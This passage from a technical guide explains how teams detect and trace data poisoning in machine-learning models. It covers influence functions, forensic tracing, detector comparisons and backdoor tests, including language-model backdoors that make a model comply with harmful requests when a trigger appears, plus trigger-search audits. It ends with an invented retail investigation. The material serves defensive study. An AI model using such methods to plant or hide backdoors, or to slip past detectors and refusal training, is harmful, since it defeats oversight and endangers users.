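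A variant called targeted RONI counts only mistakes on the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that a defender must know those inputs in advance. This requirement matters less in an investigation, because a team that has confirmed a drop on invoices can fill V with invoices. The variant still fails in the example above, and *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* likewise warns that both versions may miss records that cause errors only in combination. Testing whole batches avoids much of this problem.

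RONI also takes a lot of computation. With 8,000 records and five draws, it trains about 40,000 extra models, which is feasible for a small spam filter but not for a large neural network. It needs trusted data too, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender who could collect a lot of trusted data could just train on that.

### Influence functions

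An influence function estimates the effect of removing a record without retraining. Write L for the model's loss and θ for its parameters. The gradient ∇L gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter, and the matrix H describes how those gradients themselves change. The influence of training record z on a test item t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would increase the loss on t. With n training records, removing z should change that loss by about −I(z, t)/n. To explain a drop on invoices, the investigator averages each training record's influence across trusted invoices and looks at the records with the largest positive averages.

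For example, a model might predict the same number for every input and use half the squared error as its loss. If its training data are nine zeros and a false 10, it predicts 1. For a test item whose right answer is 0, the false record has an influence of 9 and each correct record has an influence of −1, so the formula correctly ranks the false record highest. But it also predicts that removing this record will lower the loss by 0.9, which is impossible because the whole loss is only 0.5. The approximation assumes small changes, so it can be least accurate for the most influential records.

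The matrix H is the hardest part to compute. For a model with 400 million parameters it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, so practical methods approximate it. Jagielski and colleagues used influence functions to optimise poisoned images, which took 5.4 hours for a model with about 8,000 trainable parameters. They estimated that each attack would take more than a day if all 134 million parameters were trainable. They also cite other work that found influence functions unreliable on deep networks.

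Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report a much faster calculation. They studied language models that summarise documents, with poisoned training summaries that reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed facts or introduced demographic bias. They used an approximation called DataInf, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor for models with 400 million parameters. Their method has three stages:

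1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data, compute each record's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the records with the largest values, positive or negative.
2. Check these records for signs of the four kinds of poison, such as a negative summary of a positive document.
3. Adjust the model to increase its loss on the records that remain suspect, which makes it unlearn them.

Across nine models and six datasets, between 85% and 92% of the flagged records were poisoned. Unlearning recovered 85.3% of the original behaviour on average and used a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Against attackers who knew about the defence, including some who kept each record's influence moderate, recovery was 78% to 82%.

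The 85% to 92% figure is precision, so it doesn't measure how much of the poison went unflagged. It also depends on the method's second stage, which is needed because unusually helpful records can have a large influence too. That stage's checks match the kinds of poison in the experiments, so an investigator who doesn't know what the poison looks like would have to read the high-influence records instead. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a team without clean validation data could build some from low-influence records, but poison with little influence would end up in that set.

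The investigator can test any method's list by deleting the flagged records and retraining the model. The result should be compared with that of a second run, in which the same number of random records of the same kind are deleted instead.

### Poison Forensics and tracing from known examples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that traces a misclassification back to the training records that caused it. The program groups records by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model unlearn a group and checks whether the misclassification persists. It rules out groups that weren't responsible and keeps splitting the rest until only the responsible records remain. Shan and colleagues tested it on six attacks, using images and malware. Three were backdoors with false labels, and three used correct labels. Across all the attacks, more than 98.4% of the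 records the program identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* therefore lists the program as a forensic tool for use after an attack, not as a defence. An investigator with 28 newly misclassified invoices has plenty of starting points. But the published tests covered only backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs, so the program's accuracy on subpopulation poisoning is uncertain. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for collaborative learning on private data, where an investigator can't read every participant's records.

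Relabelling often reveals a few images that are definitely poisoned, and Han and colleagues use such examples to find more. Their program, SAGE, turns each image into a list of numbers with a network trained on a separate dataset. It then decides whether the image is clean or poisoned by a vote among a small set of images that people have verified, giving the most similar ones the most weight. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers, and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

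Those attacks altered images and kept the labels correct. SAGE compares only the images, so it would need to be changed to handle false labels. Given one green car with the false label "bird", it could also flag correctly labelled pictures of green cars. An investigator could avoid this by searching only among records labelled "bird".

### Why both high and low loss can indicate poison

Many tools rank training records by loss, which is low when the model gives the record's label a high probability. Which end of the ranking to inspect depends on the kind of poisoning. Networks usually fit scattered wrong labels late, as the earlier learning curves showed, so mislabeled records have a high loss early in training. Records that contain false cues or backdoor triggers tend to have a low loss early on because those patterns are easy to learn.

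False labels concentrated in one group can be harder to find. If they outnumber the correct labels there, the model may learn the false answer as the rule for that group, and the correctly labeled records then have the high loss. An investigator should therefore read samples from both ends of the loss ranking and compare records within the affected subset.

Even for backdoors, a low loss isn't enough to identify a poisoned record. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Most poisoned images had a low loss, but so did some clean ones, so no fixed threshold could separate them. Their method, HARVEY, trains a model to specialize in the backdoor by repeatedly training it on the half of the suspect images with the lowest loss and making it unlearn the images that look clean. HARVEY then treats an image as suspect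 if this model gives the image's label a probability above one half, and uses an earlier copy of the model to recover clean images that were wrongly suspected.

In models trained on the remaining data, the trigger worked less than 2% of the time in the worst case, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell. Each of the four other methods failed against at least one of the attacks. But 10% is a high poisoning rate, and every attack used a trigger. The method has no obvious equivalent for subpopulation poisoning.

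### How detection depends on the training method

Whether models learn backdoors early also depends on how the team trains them. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the common practice of taking a network that someone else has trained and training only its last few layers on new data. They poisoned 20% of one class in CIFAR-10 with two standard backdoor attacks, BadNets and Blended, and ran six detectors. The entries give the share of poisoned images that each detector found and the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for CT.

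| Detector | BadNets, poison found | BadNets, clean flagged | Blended, poison found | Blended, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 6.08% | 6.18% | 6.00% | 5.15% |
| Activation clustering | 71.92% | 5.61% | 0.00% | 6.86% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76% | 37.19% | 64.48% | 36.81% |
| SPECTRE | 22.16% | 37.89% | 29.44% | 37.71% |
| CT | 0.00% | – | 0.00% | – |
| ASSET | 32.16% | 1.23% | 22.88% | 1.46% |

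STRIP did about as well as picking images at random, and SPECTRE did worse. Activation clustering caught most of the BadNets images, but if about 2% of all the images were poisoned, it flagged nearly four clean images for each poisoned one. CT and ASSET did poorly even with 1,000 clean images to learn from.

Several of these detectors rely on poisoned images being separate from clean ones in a network's inner layers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network, the two groups separated clearly. When they trained only the last layers, the earlier layers couldn't adapt to the trigger, and the poisoned images stayed mixed in with the clean ones.

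The order of learning also changed. A network trained from scratch learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. When only the last layers were trained, the network learned BadNets images about as fast as clean images, and Blended images more slowly. A defence that isolates the images with the lowest loss was also tested on a dataset of traffic signs. The lowest 5% contained 1,960 images, and none was poisoned under either attack.

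A team that normally trains only the last layers could therefore train a full network on the same data for the investigation. This takes more computation, but the team doesn't have to deploy that network. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for records that are clearly clean, since poison takes many forms. Their method starts with images that stay in their class's largest cluster and keep the same neighbours at several layers of the network. The method assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class.

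### Automatic defences against subpopulation poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues tested four published defences on subpopulation poisoning. TRIM fits a model, drops the records with the highest loss, refits on the rest and repeats until the selection stops changing. SEVER does the same with records whose gradients are unusual. Activation clustering looks for small, separate clusters in the activations of a network's inner layers, and spectral signatures looks for records that lie far out along the main direction of variation in those layers.

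TRIM and SEVER were given the exact number of poisoned records, which a real team wouldn't know. The table lists target damage in percentage points for face photographs, with two poisoned records for each clean one in the group.

| Attacked group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired the worst-hit group completely and made the fourth slightly worse. Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial dataset of three groups, each with 20 clean points, to show how TRIM can make a group worse. They added 30 poisoned points to one group. These outnumbered the group's clean points, so the model learned the false answer, the clean points had the highest loss, and TRIM deleted them. TRIM was the only defence that consistently did well against the regression attacks in *Manipulating Machine Learning*,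 which aimed to damage the whole model.

The other two defences had different problems. The entries below cover the worst-hit group in each dataset.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Face photographs | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
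| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering found all the poisoned photographs, but it removed a quarter of the training data, and accuracy on the affected group barely recovered. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data and found 13.3% of the poisoned reviews, slightly less than the 15% that random deletion would have found on average.

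### Whether poisoning can always be detected

Jagielski and colleagues proved that purely automatic defences are impossible for some kinds of model, while *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* claims that any successful attack can be detected. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Jagielski and colleagues assume that the data come from k non-overlapping groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learning method decides each group's label from that group's records alone. They prove that, for any dataset of n records, adding n/k or fewer poisoned records is enough to leave every such method with less than a 50% chance of producing the same model as it would from clean data. With 8,000 emails in 100 groups, that is at most 80 poisoned emails.

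The smallest of k groups has at most n/k records, so n/k false records are enough to match it, and records from other groups can't help the method decide between the two. The theorem also shows that if the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, fewer than 2αn poisoned records are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2).

Real models may not fit these assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues cite evidence that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models fit them, and that neural networks may too. But some groups in their experiments resisted attack, and none fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned records for each clean one.

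The detection theorem concerns backdoors, in which the attacker changes some records in an existing labelled dataset by adding a trigger and usually a new label. The original dataset must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of its records carries no information. The attack must also be effective, meaning that for an input with the trigger, the clean data give little support to the attacker's label and the poisoned data support only that label. Under these conditions, a test can distinguish the original dataset from the poisoned one.

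The test asks how typical an input would be of each dataset if it had a given label, and expresses the answer as a p-value. Suppose an email with a trigger has these p-values:

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Not spam | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The larger of the two values in the last column is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so no label is plausible under both datasets and the test flags the email. If the two datasets were clean and independent, the test would flag an email at most 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time.

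In experiments on CIFAR-10, the test missed 9% of poisoned items from a subtle attack called Witches' Brew and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. It also flagged 9.8% of images with a visible patch when both datasets were clean, so a flag on a strange-looking input is weak evidence that the training data was poisoned.

The theorems don't conflict, because the detection result requires a known clean dataset for comparison, which the learning methods in the impossibility result lack. The detection result also covers only changes to existing records, while subpopulation poisoning adds new ones and has no trigger. Its proof therefore doesn't extend to the poisoned invoices, although the test might well work on them if the clean dataset contained enough invoices.

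Searching the suspect data alone may fail, however sophisticated the software is, so people need to establish the correct labels for at least some of the affected group.

### Attack or honest error

Removal tests and relabelling might trace the drop to 60 invoices labelled "spam". The filter would be the same whether a saboteur or a tired contractor had entered those labels, so measuring its accuracy cannot show intent. Evidence of intent has to come from how the records arrived, and each common sign of an attack also has an innocent explanation.

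| Evidence | Why it suggests an attack | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| All the false records came from one source | An attacker may control only one supplier or account | One contractor misread the instructions, or one export script has a bug |
| The same wrong label appears throughout | A single false label teaches the model a consistent wrong answer | A form has a default value, or a labelling rule is wrong |
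| Records arrived at odd hours or from new accounts | An attacker may use throwaway accounts or aim for a deadline | A supplier works in another time zone, or staff uploaded a backlog |
| File hashes no longer match | Someone changed the files after the team recorded them | Someone compressed the images again or re-saved a spreadsheet |
| Somebody gains if this subset fails | The person had a motive | Somebody gains from almost any failure |

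The repeated label fits Jagielski and colleagues' attacks, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, as with the safety shoes at Allegro. The evidence for poisoning is stronger if the wrong label makes no sense for the item and the same labeller labelled similar items correctly.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes a 2008 method that used the time each record entered the training set as evidence. Arrival times are most useful when they can be compared with a deadline that few people knew about, such as the date of a snapshot. Even then, records that arrive just before the deadline may be innocent, because honest suppliers also rush to meet deadlines.

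A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing the file almost always changes the code. Hashes are useful for web datasets, which often store only the addresses of images, because the images can change after the dataset is compiled. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, by buying expired domains that it listed. If the attacker replaced the images, the new files would not match the original hashes. An honest new owner of a domain could also cause a mismatch by replacing the site, so the team should check what the new files contain. Matching hashes don't prove that the data is clean, because the files may have been poisoned before anyone recorded the hashes.

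Several signs together can make a strong case, but only if they don't share an innocent cause. Take the earlier ratio of 200 innocent cases for every attack, and suppose the signs occur at these invented rates:

| Sign | Share of attacks | Share of innocent cases |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated label | 80% | 20% |
| Unusual accounts | 50% | 5% |
| Broken hashes | 30% | 1% |

If the three signs (a repeated label, broken hashes and an unusual account) are independent, finding them all multiplies the odds of an attack by 4 × 10 × 30 = 1,200. This raises the odds from 1:200 to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%. But suppose that, without an attack, hashes break only during storage migrations, when an unfamiliar service account uploads every file again. Broken hashes and unusual accounts then occur together in 1% of innocent cases and 15% of attacks, so finding both multiplies the odds by 15 instead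 of 300. After including the factor of 4 for the repeated label, the probability of an attack is only about 23%.

The investigator should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If a contractor misread the instructions, the same mistake should appear in other invoices they labelled after receiving those instructions, whichever company sent the invoices. If the contractor mislabelled only one company's invoices and labelled its competitors' correctly, a misreading is much less plausible. Before accusing anyone, the team would still have to check whether a faulty rule for that company's template caused the false labels.

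## Poisoning that leaves accuracy normal

All the methods so far start from a drop in accuracy, but some poisoning doesn't cause one. A normal score on a trusted set is good evidence against availability poisoning, and normal scores on its subsets are evidence against large drops there. But these scores provide almost no evidence about how the model handles inputs that the set doesn't contain.

Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies all 1,000 emails in a trusted test set. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is below about 0.3%, but only on emails like the ones in the set. If a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary email in a million, the filter could fail on every email containing it and still have an error rate of 0.0001% on ordinary emails, while an attacker can put the phrase in every email they send.

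### Why clean data don't activate a backdoor

Khan and Abusaqer also planted backdoors in the same three models they used for their label-flipping experiments. They added a small white square to one corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and the attack success rate, which is the share of test images from other classes that the model labels 0 when they carry the square. These are the results with 20% of the images poisoned.

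| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.45% | 100% |

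Across all three poisoning rates, clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 points. The largest drop on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM. The attack success rate was at least 96.67%, even with 5% of the images poisoned.

A linear model shows why the two measurements can differ so much. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the corner pixels are black in every clean image, their weights add the same amount to the class 0 score for each one, which the model's constant term can cancel. Those weights can therefore be very large without changing any answer on clean images. A white square in the corner changes those pixels, and the large weights then determine the answer.

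The SVM's 3.3-point loss is about 2.4 standard errors, so a careful team might have noticed it. But the loss looks like the effect of ordinary label errors, and with one training run per condition it could partly be chance. Counting the labels would have been more useful, because at the 20% rate class 0 gained roughly 1,500 images on top of its original 800 or so. A count wouldn't reveal an attack that needs only a few poisoned records.

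If investigators find a suspicious mark on some training records that could be a trigger, they can add it to trusted images from every class and count how many of the model's answers switch to a single class. They should run the same test on a clean model, because natural features can also change answers, as the tennis ball does in Khaddaj and colleagues' example. Investigators can't use this test until they have a candidate trigger.

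### Poisoning aimed at one input

One changed answer is too small to show in an average, so the only way to see it is to look at that input.

Some inputs are much easier to poison than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* covers 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, each trying to get one of 100 aeroplane pictures classified as one of the nine wrong classes. Each attack slightly altered 1% of the training images and left their labels correct, and the researchers repeated it over eight training runs. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in all eight runs and 17.44% worked in three or fewer. These rates assume an attacker who knows the training data, architecture and training procedure, and attackers without that knowledge do much worse.

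The paper predicts which inputs are vulnerable without attacking them. It trains M clean models for N epochs each and calculates how often they classify the input correctly:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y}

Here fₘ,ₙ is model m after epoch n, and the term in braces is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For CIFAR-10, the score uses 100 models and 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks on images with low scores succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images with high scores, the average success rate fell as low as 47.28% for some wrong classes. When the right label is unknown, the share of predictions that go to the most common answer can replace the score.

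A team can use this to choose which inputs to check individually, starting with those that somebody would gain from having misclassified. The same clean runs also help in judging a wrong answer. If clean models get an input wrong half the time, five new models will all get it wrong about 3% of the time by chance. If clean models get it wrong once in 100 runs and five new models all get it wrong, the cause is almost certainly a change in the data or the training procedure. Inputs that clean models rarely get wrong are also the hardest to poison, so the evidence tends to be weakest for the inputs most at risk.

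### Deferred poisoning

*Deferred Poisoning*, a paper by He, Tian and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, describes an attack meant to keep validation accuracy normal while making the model much more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The paper assumes the attacker has access to the whole training set.

To measure sensitivity, they search for the smallest change to each validation image that makes the model give a wrong answer. They divide the size of this change by the size of the image and average the result over the validation set. A lower figure means a more fragile model. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with a search method called DeepFool. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

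| Dataset | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned training | Smallest change, clean training | Smallest change, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| SVHN | 94% | 89% | 2.57% | 1.24% |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy stayed the same although a change a third as large was enough to fool the model. Three networks lost at most one point there, but accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 7 on SVHN. Only the Tiny ImageNet results therefore fit what He and colleagues say in general, that clean and poisoned models have almost the same accuracy. A team with a record of earlier scores would notice the drops on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

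The extra test for this attack only requires adding ordinary random noise to the images, not searching for the smallest change. This table shows how many points of accuracy each CIFAR-10 model lost under four kinds of noise.

| Network | Training data | Gaussian | Poisson | Speckle | Rayleigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Clean | 9 | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| VGG-16 | Poisoned | 30 | 28 | 27 | 31 |
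| ResNet-18 | Clean | 21 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned | 35 | 27 | 35 | 33 |
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 15 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | Poisoned | 36 | 23 | 35 | 31 |

The poisoned models lost more accuracy than the clean ones in every case, but Poisson noise separated the two less clearly than Rayleigh noise did, so a team should try several kinds of noise. It also needs a clean model of the same architecture for comparison, since a clean ResNet-18 lost more than twice as many points under Gaussian noise as a clean VGG-16. The noise has to be strong enough to lower the clean model's accuracy somewhat, but not so strong that every model fails.

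Dropping data augmentation from the training code can make a model similarly fragile without any poisoning, so the clean model also needs the same training settings.

### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

Developers of language models seldom have a single training accuracy and validation accuracy to compare. While training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), they measure its loss on held-out text:

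loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the text. The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability. Afterwards, developers score the model on task sets, such as exam questions. Both measurements are averages, so a backdoor can leave them normal, just as it can leave accuracy normal.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity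 of the text it produced.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With the trigger, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training, and an increase of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout training, as the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show.

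For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. A validation set of 10 million tokens, split off at random from the same collection, would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Someone who read a random sample of a few thousand training documents would almost certainly miss them too.

Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model kept writing in English when they left out the trigger or replaced it with a similar-looking one. An investigator who guesses almost the right phrase may therefore see nothing unusual.

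The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers planted a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

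These were simple behaviours, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Medical misinformation and scoring by topic

Poison can also change a model's ordinary answers without changing its benchmark scores. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The resulting models could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. NYU Langone reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to produce harmful models and that standard benchmarks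 didn't detect them.

Accuracy probably stays normal partly because few questions in a medical exam concern any one treatment, so wrong answers about it barely change the average score. A model may also choose the right option in a multiple-choice exam and still repeat a false claim from the poisoned data when a patient asks an open question.

Scoring by topic is the equivalent of the subset search described earlier. A team might write 50 questions, some of them open-ended, on each of 40 medical topics and compare the model's score on each topic with an earlier model's. As with any trusted set, the answers must be independent of the training data, so experts should supply them and grade the responses to the open-ended questions.

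Topic scores still miss several kinds of poisoning. They don't detect a backdoor, because the questions don't contain the trigger. They also miss poisoning on any topic the test leaves out. A single false claim about one drug might affect only one question in 50, which barely changes the score. Because the scores measure only whether answers are correct, they also miss a model that gives accurate but hostile answers about one company.

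Scores for written text have a similar weakness. Developers often grade summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. If the reference is "The drug is safe for children", the summary "The drug is not safe for children" contains every word of it. Thota and Nilizadeh studied poisoned summarisation models that reversed sentiment or changed facts but still had normal ROUGE scores.

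Thota and Nilizadeh propose a test for teams that have only the finished model. It makes small edits to a document without changing its meaning, then measures how often the summary stops using the opening sentence. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these edits as clean ones. In their experiments, the test detected every poisoned model with no false alarms, and it still detected 95% to 98% when the attacker knew about the defence. These results are unusually good, and other researchers would need to repeat them on models from other sources. Checking the facts and sentiment in a sample of summaries directly is slower, but the results are easier to interpret.

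### ToxScreen

An auditor often receives a language model without its training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an auditor can find a backdoor's trigger. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know whether the model is poisoned and has no clean version of it.

The researchers fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six public models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, giving very negative answers, and writing negatively about one named person. For each configuration, they also fine-tuned a control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

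Their most successful method is a simple search, which:

1. draws about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary;
2. inserts each one into about 150 test prompts;
3. records how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour;
4. ranks the tokens by that rate.

Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, it produced the behaviour on 97% of prompts. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, but never found the real trigger.

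The search shows whether a trigger on the list stands out, which is easier than coming up with the trigger in the first place. Some misses were also unavoidable because the backdoor hadn't worked. The strongest attack on the 70-billion-parameter model's sentiment, for example, succeeded on only 8% of prompts.

The paper reports no overall false-alarm rate. In the clean controls for several safety classifiers, no token stood out the way the trigger did. But in one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of the non-trigger candidates succeeded on at least 53% of prompts. In a classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank there was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues consider a model this easy to jailbreak suspicious in itself, though poor safety training could also be the cause.

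A token can also rank high by chance. If a model shows the behaviour on 10% of prompts regardless of which token is used, and each answer is an independent draw, the best of 24,000 tokens will still score about 21% on 150 prompts. An auditor should therefore retest the leading candidates on new prompts.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues use a second measurement. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request, θ its weights and x its input. They calculate

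σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x

σ₁ measures how strongly a change in the input can alter the way the refusal signal depends on the weights. It should fall when a trigger bypasses refusal, so the method divides σ₁ with the candidate trigger by σ₁ without it. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives no exact rates for this step, and its description of the method uses a cut-off of 0.70 instead of 0.80. An auditor would have to check the cut-off on models known to be clean.

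Some triggers are ideas rather than fixed strings. When the researchers trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response on up to 97% of prompts. An auditor therefore needs only a phrase from the right category to find such a trigger, which isn't true of exact-phrase triggers like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

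The backdoored models' average scores over four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean controls. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%, falling in models with the refusal backdoor and rising in those with sentiment or entity backdoors. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning, but an auditor without a clean version of the model has no baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning might also move the score.

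Most of the models had 10% of their fine-tuning examples poisoned, and many triggers were only a few tokens long. A list of tokens would not contain the triggers that the researchers say would be most dangerous, those that depend on the model's awareness of its situation.

### Which measurement can reveal which poisoning

The entries for subset scores and trusted sets come from the earlier sections. Each measurement can miss an attack, and a positive result can have a cause other than poisoning.

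| Poisoning type | Usual score on clean data | Measurement that can reveal it | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning with wrong labels | Falls | Validation accuracy, and the training log | A trusted set |
| Unlearnable examples | Falls sharply | Validation accuracy, and how well a simple model fits the training data | A trusted set, or older data for comparison |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Barely moves | Accuracy on each subset, compared with a clean model | Enough trusted items in the subset |
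| Targeted poisoning | Normal | The answer on each important input, over several training runs | A list of those inputs and their right answers |
| Backdoor in a classifier | Normal or slightly lower | Share of answers that switch to one class when the suspected trigger is present | A candidate trigger and a clean model |
| Deferred poisoning | Normal or several points lower | Loss of accuracy under random noise | A clean model with the same architecture and settings |
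| Backdoor in a language model | Normal | Rate of the unwanted behaviour with each candidate trigger | A known behaviour to test for, and a list that includes the trigger |
| False information about one topic | Normal | Score on each topic, including open questions | Answers from independent experts |
| Hostility towards one person or company | Normal | Sentiment of answers about each name | A list of likely targets |
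| Poisoned summaries | Normal ROUGE | Checks of facts and sentiment, and sensitivity to small edits | Source documents and a clean model |

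## A worked investigation from alarm to verdict

In this invented case, an online shop uses a classifier to sort product listings into categories. It retrains the classifier every month on about 80,000 listings labelled by six outside suppliers. The shop's own staff collected and labelled a trusted set of 10,000 listings. After the latest retraining, training accuracy is 98.5%, the same as last month, but accuracy on the trusted set has fallen from 93.0% to 92.4%.

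Before testing anything, the team copies both models, the month's training files and the upload logs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making such copies before any containment and recording who handles them. Cleaning the data first could destroy the evidence of how it went wrong.

### From the alarm to one batch

The team first rescores last month's model on the trusted set. It gets 93.0% again, so the evaluation hasn't changed and the cause lies in the new model. If the old model had also scored 92.4%, the team would have looked for edited labels or a fault in the scoring code. The steady training accuracy rules out very little, because failing to fit 400 bad records out of 80,000 would have lowered it by only half a point.

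A fall of 0.6 points across 10,000 listings means 60 fewer correct classifications. If the loss were spread evenly, a group of 200 would lose about one. But when the team scores each category separately, accuracy on the 200 child car seats has fallen from 92% to 61%. The model now gets 66 of the seats wrong that it used to get right, and 4 right that it used to get wrong, a net loss of 62. The other 9,800 listings have a net gain of two correct classifications. McNemar's test on the car seats gives a p-value of about two in a quadrillion, which would remain significant after correcting for any number of subsets the team could have searched.

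Availability poisoning is now unlikely, because it would have damaged more than one category. The cause could still be subpopulation poisoning, accidental label errors, an unlucky training run, a software fault that affects only car seats, or a change in the correct answers. If accuracy had fallen evenly across categories, the team would have checked the training code and settings first.

Next, the staff collect 200 new car-seat listings from the current month and label them under the shop's written rules. The new model gets 60% of them right, with a Wilson interval of 53% to 67%, and the old model gets 91%. The drop appears again in new listings, so it is not a product of the search. The listings haven't become harder and the rules haven't changed, because either would have lowered the old model's score too. If both models had scored 60%, the staff would have investigated distribution shift.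 If both had scored about 91%, the original drop would have been limited to the first 200 listings, perhaps because many came from one seller.

That leaves something in the retraining as the cause. The team retrains six times, leaving out one supplier's new records each time. Accuracy on car seats returns to 91% only when the team leaves out supplier D's 400 new records. In five control runs, each with a different seed and 400 randomly chosen records left out, accuracy is between 60% and 63%. Accuracy without supplier D's records is at least 28 points higher than in the controls, more than nine times the controls' 3-point spread.

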